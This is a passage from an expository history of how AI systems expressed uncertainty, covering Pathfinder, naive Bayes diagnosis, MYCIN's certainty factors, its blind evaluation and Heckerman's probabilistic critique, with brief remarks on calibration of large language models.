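# How AI systems have represented their own ignorance, from expert systems to large language models

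## What it means for a machine to represent its own ignorance

A program that gives advice represents its own ignorance when its output shows how far a user can rely on it. The sign can be a number, such as a 70% probability, or a refusal to answer. A doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis will probably order another test if it is marked as doubtful, but may start treatment if it is marked as certain. Researchers have worked on such signs since the first programs for medical diagnosis, around 1960. The problem became central in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists to questions in a narrow field, and it has returned with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots.

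### Three kinds of ignorance in one diagnosis

The word "ignorance" covers at least three different conditions, and all of them can arise in a single lymph-node biopsy. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, an expert system that helps pathologists identify lymph-node diseases from tissue under a microscope. The paper gives the example of a patient for whom the pathologist puts the probability of mononucleosis, a benign infection, at 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, at 0.1. The two can look alike. A patient with mononucleosis who is misdiagnosed with Hodgkin's disease goes through painful and debilitating treatment unnecessarily, while mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis is often lethal.

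The figures 0.9 and 0.1 represent doubt about which of two known diseases the patient has. They are useful even if nobody can reduce that doubt, since a 10% chance of an untreated cancer may be reason enough to act.

The same two figures could, however, come from very different situations. The pathologist may have examined everything and found the case ambiguous, or may have barely looked, so that the 0.9 reflects only that mononucleosis is much more common than the other disease. In the second situation, the pathologist needs more evidence. Pathfinder covers more than 130 features of a case and calculates which unobserved feature would be most worth the cost of checking. But the two probabilities alone do not show whether the pathologist has checked those features.

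Now suppose that the patient has none of the 60 or so diseases on Pathfinder's list. The question then lies outside the system's knowledge, but its probabilities still add up to one, all assigned to diseases the patient doesn't have. More tests may not help, because each result only shifts probability among the listed diseases. Heckerman and colleagues thought it reasonable to treat the list as complete, given its length. This is a closed-world assumption, which treats the listed possibilities as the only ones. It is much easier to defend for a system that diagnoses lymph-node diseases than for a chatbot that accepts any question.

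### Expert systems and language models

*Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) defines an expert system as a reasoning system that performs at least about as well as a human expert within a specified domain. Most well-known expert systems consisted of rules of the form "if e then h", where e is a piece of evidence and h a hypothesis. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman) gives the example "if chest pain and shortness of breath, then heart attack", with the number 0.9 attached to show how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. Rules can form chains. If the patient grimaces, one rule supports chest pain, which is then evidence in the rule about heart attacks.

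An expert system stores its rules and facts in a knowledge base, and a separate program does the reasoning. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes this separation as the guiding principle behind MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections, because it made the program more flexible. The separation also lets someone read the knowledge base and find that it contains nothing about, say, viral infections.

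A large language model has no such list. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train on an enormous body of text. For each stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write, the model selects a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Whatever it has absorbed about mononucleosis is spread over the same numbers that produce its grammar. At this stage the model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. People or programs grade its responses, and developers adjust the numbers again to make responses like the well-graded ones more probable. The token probabilities then reflect what earned good grades as well as what usually follows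 in written text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that training on human ratings distorts a model's internal probability estimates. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, but the reply, called its verbalized confidence, is itself generated text.

### Bayes' theorem

Probability theory has a standard rule for changing one's mind in the light of evidence. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio links them: it is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

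posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

If the lymph-node patient must have either Hodgkin's disease or mononucleosis, the prior odds of Hodgkin's are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tissue feature appears in 80% of Hodgkin's cases and 5% of mononucleosis cases, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16. If the pathologist sees the feature, the odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 16/25, or 0.64, so the cancer is now the more likely diagnosis. The prior matters as much as the evidence, though. If the prior probability of Hodgkin's had been one in a thousand, the same observation would have raised it only to about 1.6%.

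Suppose now that the pathologist sees a second feature with the same percentages. The pathologist can multiply the odds by 16 again only if the two features are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true disease is known, seeing one feature doesn't change the probability of the other. The odds are then 256 to 9, a probability of 0.97. If both features are signs of one underlying change in the tissue and always appear together, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 0.64. Real features do depend on each other to some degree. Heckerman and colleagues report that in certain diseases an abundance of follicles, round clusters of cells, greatly raises the chance that the channels between them are damaged.

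The theorem works the same whether its inputs come from counting cases or from an expert's judgment. Builders of expert systems relied mostly on judgment. The last version of Pathfinder described in 1992 held more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million, and measuring them all by experiment would have taken far too much time and money.

### Calibration and the Brier score

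Probabilities based on judgment need to be checked against outcomes. A source of probabilities is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the usual overall measure, now called the Brier score. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a fair way to grade forecasts. In the form now common for question-answering programs, the score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is correct, and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

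Suppose a program gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. Had the program stated 70% every time, the score would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49)/100 = 0.21. A little algebra shows why. If a fraction q of the answers is right and the program always states p, the score equals

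(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misstating one's confidence, here 0.2² = 0.04, and it is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by stating anything other than their true belief. The second term remains even when the program is honest, because giving every answer the same confidence does not separate the good answers from the bad.

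A calibrated program can still be uninformative. A program that picks at random on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence is calibrated, because it is right a quarter of the time, but it has no information about the answers. Its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as a baseline for testing language models. Lower scores are better, so the random guesser beats the calibrated program that is right 70% of the time, which scores 0.21. This happens because q(1 − q) is largest when q is one half and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. Five of the fifteen models in their test scored worse than the random guesser. That may indicate a real failing in some of them, but a model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would also have scored worse, at 0.25, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

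A user wants a program that sorts its answers by how likely they are to be right. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, as before, but the program states 100% confidence in 60 answers, all of them correct, and 25% in the other 40, of which 10 are correct. Accuracy has not changed and calibration is still perfect, but the score falls from 0.21 to 0.075, and the user now knows which 40 answers to check.

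All of this concerns doubt, and only on the questions in the test. A good Brier score doesn't show whether a particular 60% estimate came from conflicting evidence or from no evidence, and it doesn't guarantee a good score on kinds of questions the testers left out.

### The problem around 1970

Bayes' theorem was available and its arithmetic was easy, but the builders of expert systems looked elsewhere because it needs so many probabilities. A patient may have several diseases at once, so n possible diseases give 2ⁿ combinations. Henrion and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 1 prior probabilities and, for m yes-or-no findings, 2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) conditional ones. Three diseases and three findings require 63 numbers. Better computers would not have solved this, because the numbers did not exist. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, remarked that with fifty or sixty findings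 a patient's particular combination is probably "unique in the history of the universe", which makes it hard to collect statistics on.

In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed two simplifying assumptions for medical diagnosis. The first is that the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases. The second is that the findings are conditionally independent given the disease. The result is the simple Bayes model, which critics nicknamed "idiot's Bayes" and textbooks now call naive Bayes. To use it, one multiplies the prior probability of each disease by the probability of each finding in that disease, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

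Warner, Toronto and colleagues applied the model to congenital heart disease in their 1961 paper *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. Their program used 50 findings to choose among 33 diagnoses, one of them a normal heart. If every diagnosis and finding is a yes-or-no variable, a model with no simplifying assumptions needs about 10²⁵ probabilities. Allowing only one diagnosis per patient reduces the total to about 4 × 10¹⁶, which is still too many to estimate. Also assuming independence reduces it to fewer than 1,700, few enough to print on a journal page. They took these probabilities from published data, the records of 1,035 patients and, for rare defects, estimates based on how the defect affects the body.

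They were aware of their assumptions. They left out clubbing of the fingers as a separate finding because it occurs in the same patients as severe cyanosis (blueness of the skin), and they warned that redundant symptoms would produce "an unreal increase in the probability" of some diseases. They also gave certain combinations of defects their own lines in the table, which partly relaxes the assumption that each patient has only one disease. This works for a few combinations but soon becomes unmanageable as the number grows.

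The model did very well in small fields. A British program for acute abdominal pain, built by Tim de Dombal and colleagues, averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, while expert physicians averaged 65% to 80%, according to Henrion and colleagues. But critics in the early 1970s argued that these fields were too small to resemble real practice and that the model's errors would become unacceptable in larger ones. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study that supports this, in which a simple Bayes program became significantly less accurate as its designers added features. The investigators traced the decline to findings that were not independent.

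The model also dealt with only one of the three kinds of ignorance, doubt about which of the listed diseases a patient had. With no findings entered, it returned the prior probabilities in the same format as a conclusion drawn from twenty tests. Because the final step rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, a patient with an unlisted disease would still receive a full set of probabilities for the listed ones.

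Many researchers concluded that probability was the wrong tool. Heckerman (2023) recalls in *Heckerthoughts* that when he arrived at Stanford in the early 1980s, after six years of physics, he was surprised to hear that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. Charniak argued in 1983 that this conclusion was mistaken, because any method has to settle how much a new symptom should shift belief. If the answer depends on every other symptom present, no method has the numbers it needs. But the Stanford team that built MYCIN had already moved away from probability in the 1970s. MYCIN's medical experts had described their inferences with words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, so the rules needed weights. The team first tried probabilities between 0 and 1, using Bayes' theorem to combine them. They gradually stopped treating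 the weights as probabilities and devised the certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion.

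## How MYCIN assigned and combined certainty factors

The Stanford group gave up on plain probability largely because its doctors could not supply enough numbers. A program that recommends drugs would have needed the probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires, plus figures for the costs and benefits of each treatment. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that the group could not get that many separate numbers from infectious-disease experts. They could get one number per rule. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a typical rule: if an organism is gram-positive (a standard stain turns it violet), round, and grows in chains, there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that it is a streptococcus.

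Probability was also a poor match for the experts' language. If 0.7 were the probability of streptococcus, the rule's author would also have to accept a 0.3 probability that the organism is something else, based on three findings that all point to streptococcus. A doctor who says that findings "suggest" a diagnosis is not offering evidence against it. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote a doctoral thesis on MYCIN, spent months reading statistics and the philosophy of science, especially the theory of confirmation, which studies how evidence supports a hypothesis. This reading led to the certainty factor.

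### Belief and disbelief

Suppose that some evidence e makes a hypothesis h more probable. Shortliffe's measure of belief (MB) is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the prior and P(h|e) the posterior. If a finding raises the probability of an infection from 0.2 to 0.6, the doubt falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so MB is 0.5. If the evidence makes h less probable, MB is zero and the measure of disbelief (MD) applies instead. It is the share of the prior probability that the evidence removes:

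MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h)

If a finding lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.05, the measure of disbelief (MD) is 0.75, because the probability has fallen by 75%. The certainty factor (CF) was originally the measure of belief (MB) minus MD. Under this definition, a finding with a CF of 0.7 for streptococcus has a CF of −0.7 for "not streptococcus", so the same evidence never supports both a hypothesis and its denial.

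The formulas defined what the numbers meant, but the experts did not use the formulas to calculate them. In effect, the builders asked how much more strongly an expert believed the conclusion after learning that the conditions held, and wrote down the answer. The figures for a few rules, such as those linking the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, came from published studies.

If an expert misunderstood the question and gave the posterior probability, the error would often have been small. With a prior of 0.01 and a posterior of 0.7, MB is 0.697. The builders relied on this when they left priors out, since MYCIN's main task was to identify an organism from a long list, and each organism on the list had a small prior. But the program used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where at least one answer must have a prior of one half or more. With a prior of 0.5 and a posterior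 of 0.7, the CF is only 0.4.

### Combining rules

When two rules with strengths X and Y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as X + Y(1 − X), which gives the same result in either order. If the rules have strengths 0.4 and 0.6 and their conditions certainly hold, the first removes 0.4 of the doubt, leaving 0.6. The second removes 0.6 of what is left, leaving 0.24, so the combined CF is 0.76.

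Now a third rule counts against the conclusion with a strength of 0.5. The original program kept separate totals for and against and subtracted one from the other, which leaves 0.26. This could let a single contrary rule overwhelm almost any amount of support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* has an example in which eight or nine favourable rules bring the total to about 0.999. One contrary rule of 0.8 then cuts it to 0.199, just low enough for the program to treat the conclusion as unknown. William van Melle, a member of the group, therefore changed the formula in about 1977. The new version divides the difference by one minus the smaller of the two strengths:

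(0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52

In the example with eight or nine favourable rules, the result is now above 0.99.

Van Melle's version also needed less memory, because the program stored only one running number for each hypothesis. As Shortliffe points out, though, a CF of 0 can mean either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against is equally strong. A single number loses this difference. The two separate totals had preserved it in memory (0 and 0 in one case, perhaps 0.7 and 0.7 in the other), although the rules used only the net figure.

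When several rules support the same conclusion, their combined certainty factor rises quickly towards 1. Ten rules of 0.2 each combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, although an expert would call each rule weak. This seldom caused trouble in MYCIN, where most conclusions depended on a single rule, but its builders accepted that enough weak evidence would raise every hypothesis to 0.99.

The combined CF also depends on how the rule writer divides knowledge into rules. Suppose that each of three findings, A, B and C, supports a conclusion with a CF of 0.5, and a patient has all three. Three separate rules give a combined CF of 0.875, but one rule with the condition "A or B or C" gives 0.5, because the program takes the highest CF among the alternatives and applies the rule once. MYCIN's builders knew of the discrepancy and doubted that it mattered much in practice.

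### Chains of rules and the 0.2 cutoff

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism. It retrieves the rules that bear on the goal, and if a rule's condition is still unresolved, it tries further rules or displays a question. A doctor who doesn't know the answer can type "unknown", and the program then ignores any rule it cannot apply without that answer. Doctors can also indicate how certain they are of an answer. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) reproduces a consultation in which the doctor names the gastrointestinal tract as the place where the organism entered the body, and adds a 6 to mark the answer as uncertain.

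Most rules have several conditions, which must all hold. MYCIN takes the lowest CF among them and multiplies it by the CF of the rule. In one of Shortliffe's examples, an organism is gram-negative (CF 1.0), rod-shaped (0.8) and aerobic, meaning that it grows in air (0.6). A rule with a CF of 0.8 links these features to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae. The lowest CF is 0.6, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. CFs shrink quickly over long chains of rules. If a fact is certain but three rules with CFs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 separate it from the goal, the goal gets a CF of only 0.196.

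MYCIN treated a value as known only if its CF was above 0.2, and a condition at or below 0.2 stopped the rule from applying. Shortliffe chose this threshold by trial. It spared the doctor questions that could hardly affect the outcome. It also kept the program from recommending treatment on slight evidence, since a sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease. The cutoff was abrupt, so a condition at 0.20 contributed nothing to a conclusion even though one at 0.21 counted.

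The cutoff gave MYCIN an explicit way to handle its own ignorance. The programmers wrote functions named KNOWN, NOTKNOWN, DEFINITE and NOTDEFINITE, which tested how well the program had established a value, whatever the value was. Rules could use these tests as conditions. One rule about bacterial families, for instance, applied only if the identity of the organism was "not known with certainty". But "unknown" could mean that nobody had looked, that the evidence was weak, or that strong evidence pointed both ways.

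### What the numbers meant

By definition, a CF measures a change in probability, but the experts' numbers also partly reflected other things, such as how important it was to act. One MYCIN rule suggests treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas* but leaves out several other organisms that can also infect burns. *Pseudomonas* infection is often fatal and resists most of the common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it.

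A certainty factor (CF) could also express doubt about the rule itself. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a CF of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raises the probability by a fairly precise 20%, or that the rule's author believed in some positive association but was only 20% certain of it. An author who was 90% sure that the right figure was 0.5 had nowhere to record the 90%. The distinction matters to the user because a doubtful rule is a reason to consult a specialist or the literature, whereas an improbable but deadly organism may be a reason to start treatment at once.

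The CFs used in practice were inconsistent with their definition. When only one of several hypotheses can be true, their supporting CFs should never add up to more than 1, because MB is never larger than the posterior probability. Yet in one of van Melle's sample sessions, the program lists the possible identities of a single organism as *E. coli* at 0.74, *Bacteroides* at 0.7 and several others. The first two alone add up to 1.44. Shortliffe had noticed such violations by early 1976 and wrote in an internal memo that they were frequent.

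Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the group to say whether it was modelling how doctors actually think or how they ought to think. The group was doing neither; it wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could follow.

### The e-mails of 1976

In February 1976 the ambiguity became a practical problem. Victor Yu, a doctor writing MYCIN's rules for meningitis, was using many CFs of 0.2 or less, in steps of 0.05. On its own, such a rule could never make anything "known". Yu wanted small clinical clues to add up until they justified treatment, as they do for a doctor. Two rules of 0.1 combine to give 0.19, which still counts as unknown, but three give 0.27, which counts as known.

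Carli Scott summarized the group's discussion in an e-mail of 26 February, explaining that Yu had first adjusted various certainty factors until the scale worked with the cutoff and the combining formula. After that, he assigned each new number from the scale, and if the program gave a bad answer, he looked for missing medical information rather than changing the numbers. Scott was satisfied with this. Bruce Buchanan, a senior member of the project, did not doubt that the rules worked, but he was uneasy about the certainty-factor model, "which we all know needs improving", and did not want Yu to depend on a formula that the group hoped to replace.

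Bill Clancey, a student on the project, objected to the small numbers. He wrote of the cutoff, "Above that point I know something; below it I know nothing," and could not see how something the program defined as not known could be evidence. He had also found that changes of 0.2 in CFs above the cutoff hardly affected the program, whereas below it small changes could decide whether a rule fired.

Jan Aikins doubted that medicine was exact enough to distinguish 0.175 from 0.2. She also passed on a Stanford professor's warning that East Coast specialists would probably not accept Stanford's numbers, and argued that a rigorous definition would invite disagreement. Yu replied that inviting disagreement was an advantage, because the program's advice affected people's lives, and if another doctor had data against one of its numbers, the group "had better know about it".

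I think most readers would agree that Yu had the better of that exchange, since nobody can correct a number that is too vague to dispute. But a clear scale for single rules does not determine how to combine them, and Clancey took up that problem in a memo a few days later. He made up three rules about whether to expect rain. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain counts 0.1 in favour, many clouds count another 0.1, and summer counts −0.9. Each number seemed right to him on its own. The program's formula combined them to give −0.71, but Clancey would have said 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in a season when he expects neither. Van Melle's later formula gives −0.88, which is even further from Clancey's figure.

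Clancey concluded that the rules only looked like separate pieces of knowledge. When findings change each other's meaning, a single rule has to cover them together. Shortliffe's thesis had already required this, but Clancey admitted that he had read it several times without appreciating the point.

The group never fully met the requirement, partly because it wanted overlapping rules so that one missing test would not ruin a consultation. A high fever and a high white-cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, and a doctor may have only one of the two. When both are available, though, the program can count much the same information twice. The builders tried to compensate by hand, grouping related findings into one rule or choosing CFs with the overlap in mind. They called this solution "not entirely satisfactory".

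### The blind evaluation

In January 1976, Shortliffe wrote a memo on the model's weaknesses that compared five alternatives and recommended serious consideration of one that also used prior probabilities. The group never built it, partly because time was short but mainly because MYCIN's decisions were already proving excellent.

The best evidence for that came from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, with at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and asked eight people unconnected with the project to prescribe drugs from the same summaries: five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatments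 the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one or that one set came from a computer. For each case, each specialist first gave their own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

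| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases in which a majority of judges accepted the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, while the student failed to do so in three cases. The doctors who had treated the patients didn't miss any either, but they tended to achieve this by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six cases, they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

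This was a strong result for a program of the 1970s, and the blinding makes it hard to attribute to prejudice for or against computers. It does not prove that MYCIN was better than the best specialists, because MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the top-rated Stanford specialist received 50, on only ten patients. The overall statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but a weak student alone could produce that result. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four judges chose penicillin alone, but the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable.

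### Rounding the numbers

In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the advice depended on the CFs. They took the same ten cases and rounded every rule's CF to a coarser scale. A scale of five intervals, for instance, allows only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for positive evidence. The program then combined the rounded numbers in the usual way.

| Intervals on the scale | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
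|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into five intervals changed none of the treatments. Using two intervals, which left only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, changed nine of the ten lists of organisms but only three of the treatments. The builders concluded that the rules did not need finely tuned numbers, and that four or five degrees of strength were enough for their experts.

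The five-interval test left many rules unchanged, because the experts' favourite values, 0.8 and 0.2, both lie exactly on that scale. With two intervals, 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0, which turns strong evidence into certainty and deletes weak evidence. The five-interval result still partly settles the argument of 1976. On that scale, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 must all become either 0 or 0.2, so the treatments in these ten cases did not depend on such fine steps.

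MYCIN's structure explains much of this stability. Its chains were short, the conditions of its rules were often certain, and few conclusions required combining several rules. At the end, the program ranked the organisms by CF and cut the list at the largest gap, so a change in a CF mattered only if it moved an organism across the gap. Even a different list often led to the same drug. In van Melle's sample consultation, the program names four possible organisms and recommends gentamicin, which covers them all.

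MYCIN's good advice is weak evidence that its certainty factors (CFs) were right. If many different sets of CFs lead to the same prescription, a correct prescription doesn't show which set is correct. The judges in the blind evaluation rated treatments and never saw a CF. Only a calibration test could have shown whether the CFs were right, but a CF of 0.7 doesn't specify what share of the conclusions at that level should be true. By definition, it corresponds to a posterior probability of 0.85 if the prior was 0.5 and about 0.70 if the prior was 0.01, and MYCIN did not store priors. If an expert had raised the CF because the organism was dangerous, it would not correspond to any frequency.

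By the time MYCIN's builders Buchanan and Shortliffe edited the project's papers into a book, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), they thought certainty factors (CFs) were better regarded as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they called their attempt at a theoretical justification "flawed" and described the model as a set of rules of thumb for combining uncertainty and utility. They trusted it to sort hypotheses into rough groups with high, medium, low or no support, but not to rank the hypotheses within a group. Rough groups were enough for choosing a drug that covers half a dozen organisms. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, had published a formal analysis of the model's assumptions in 1976, and the builders agreed with him that the model might fail in other applications. If MYCIN had needed to name the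 single best diagnosis, they wrote, there would have been reason to doubt that the hypothesis with the highest CF was the right one.

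## Why certainty factors give wrong answers

MYCIN's builders defined a certainty factor (CF) as a change in belief, but the program also ranked organisms by their CFs, as if the numbers measured how probable each organism was. Adams pointed out in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) that the hypothesis with the higher CF can be the less probable one. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The evidence removes half of the doubt about the first, giving it a CF of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and three quarters of the doubt about the second, giving it a CF of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The program would rank the second higher, although its probability is still lower. Adams noted that this could not happen if all hypotheses had the same prior probability, but some infections are far more common than others.

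The same confusion may have affected the numbers that went into the program. The builders recalled asking experts how much a finding would strengthen their belief. But *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, a 1985 workshop paper by Horvitz and Heckerman, cites Lawrence Fagan of the MYCIN group as saying that the experts gave absolute beliefs. If so, the program would count the prior again with every rule. Suppose that 30% of patients have some condition and that two findings are unrelated to it. The probability of the condition given either finding is still 0.3. If an expert enters 0.3 in both rules, the program combines them to get 0.51, although neither finding is evidence of the condition.

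Horvitz and Heckerman found the same mistake in INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. Experts rated how strongly a finding should make a doctor consider a disease, on a scale from 0 to 5. Its builders described these ratings as "somewhat analogous to a posterior probability", yet the program added them up as if each were a separate change in belief.

### Heckerman's proof

The definition of a CF contradicts the formula for combining CFs, so asking the experts better questions would not have been enough. David Heckerman proved the contradiction in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, written for the same workshop. His example is a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.4, one finding in its favour (CF 0.7) and one against it (CF −0.5).

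If the favourable finding comes first, it removes 70% of the doubt, so the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.82. The contrary finding then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the contrary finding halves 0.4 to 0.2, and the favourable one then removes 70% of the remaining doubt, raising the probability to 0.76. The same two findings lead to 0.41 or 0.76, depending on which the doctor enters first. MYCIN's later formula gives a combined CF of 0.4 in either order. By the original definition, that corresponds to a probability of 0.64, which matches neither result.

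Heckerman traced the problem to an asymmetry in the definition of certainty factors (CFs), which divides a rise in a hypothesis's probability by its prior distance from certainty, and a fall by its prior distance from zero. Each finding changes both distances, so the same CF represents a different change in probability after each step.

His repair began with the properties that the builders had wanted CFs to have. The order and grouping of the evidence should not matter, a CF of 0 should change nothing, and equal and opposite CFs should cancel out. A rule should also have the same CF whatever other evidence is already known. Heckerman proved that any measure with these properties is a function of the likelihood ratio, L. One such function reproduces MYCIN's later combining formula exactly:

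CF = (L − 1)/L if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1 if L is less than 1

If two rules each have a CF of 0.5, each has a likelihood ratio of 2, since (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios of independent findings, which gives 4, and (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. MYCIN's formula gives the same CF, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The new definition also removes the contradiction in Heckerman's example. A CF of 0.7 now means a ratio of 3.33, and a CF of −0.5 means a ratio of 0.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.67, which raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.53 whichever rule is applied first.

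MYCIN's builders wanted to avoid Bayes' theorem, but their formula turned out to be a special case of it. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed the underlying idea in 1878, when he described the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a "weight of evidence" that can be added up. Alan Turing and others later rediscovered it.

Other functions of L also have the required properties. Richard Duda, a designer of the expert system PROSPECTOR, had studied one of them, (L − 1)/(L + 1). On that scale, a CF of 0.5 means a likelihood ratio of 3, and two such rules combine to give 0.8. An expert who says "0.5" could therefore mean that the evidence doubles the odds, as on MYCIN's scale, or triples them, as on Duda's. Heckerman suggested asking the more precise question of how probable the hypothesis would be after this finding if its probability had started at 0.5. An answer of 0.75 means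 a likelihood ratio of 3, or a CF of 0.67 on MYCIN's scale.

None of this solves the ranking problem. Under the new definition, Adams's two hypotheses have CFs of 0.56 and 0.94, so the less probable one still ranks first. Ranking hypotheses by probability requires their priors, and MYCIN did not store any.

### The hidden assumptions

Under Heckerman's repair, a rule has the same CF whatever else is known only if the findings are conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This is a stronger assumption than the simple Bayes model makes. That model, which MYCIN's builders had wanted to improve on, requires independence only within each disease.

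With two hypotheses, such as infected and not infected, these assumptions are the same. With three or more, they differ, because "not this disease" covers a mixture of other diseases. Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate this in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987) with three jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one white bean and one black, jar 2 holds two white, and jar 3 holds two black. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw beans from it without looking inside, putting each one back before drawing again.

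Consider the rule "if the bean is black, then it is jar 1". Its correct CF depends on the earlier draws:

| Drawn before | Probability of jar 1 before the black bean | Probability after it | Correct CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One white bean | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| One black bean | 1/3 | 1/5 | −0.5 |

So the rule needs a CF of 0, 1 or −0.5, but it can have only one. Simple Bayes solves this problem exactly, because the draws are independent given any particular jar. They are not independent given "not jar 1", because each of the other two jars holds beans of a single colour, so the first draw determines the colour of the second.

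Heckerman gives a more practical example, identifying an unknown aircraft from its speed, size and the heat it gives off. These clues may be independent for any one type of aircraft. But among aircraft of all other types, some are small and fast and others large and slow, so size is a clue to speed. He considers the CF model's assumptions "essentially impossible to satisfy" when there are more than two hypotheses, and MYCIN had 120 organisms on its list.

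According to Heckerman, the rules must also form a tree, so that a piece of evidence can reach a conclusion by only one route. Otherwise the program may count the same evidence twice. MYCIN's rules did not form a tree, and its builders added special procedures to handle multiple routes.

If a fact counts in favour of a conclusion, its absence must count against it, at least slightly. MYCIN's formula for chains of rules ignores this. In an example from Heckerman, enjoying solo backpacking is evidence against being an extrovert, and being an extrovert is evidence for doing social work. If the only evidence is that someone likes backpacking alone, MYCIN's formula leaves the belief about social work unchanged. If being an introvert counts against social work as strongly as being an extrovert counts for it, Heckerman's version gives a change in belief of −0.2.

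### Rules borrowed from logic

The builders of expert systems liked rules because they could add, remove or edit one without touching the others. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1988), call this syntactic modularity. They distinguish it from semantic modularity, which means that each rule remains correct whatever the other rules are. Logical rules have both properties, but uncertain rules are usually only syntactically modular.

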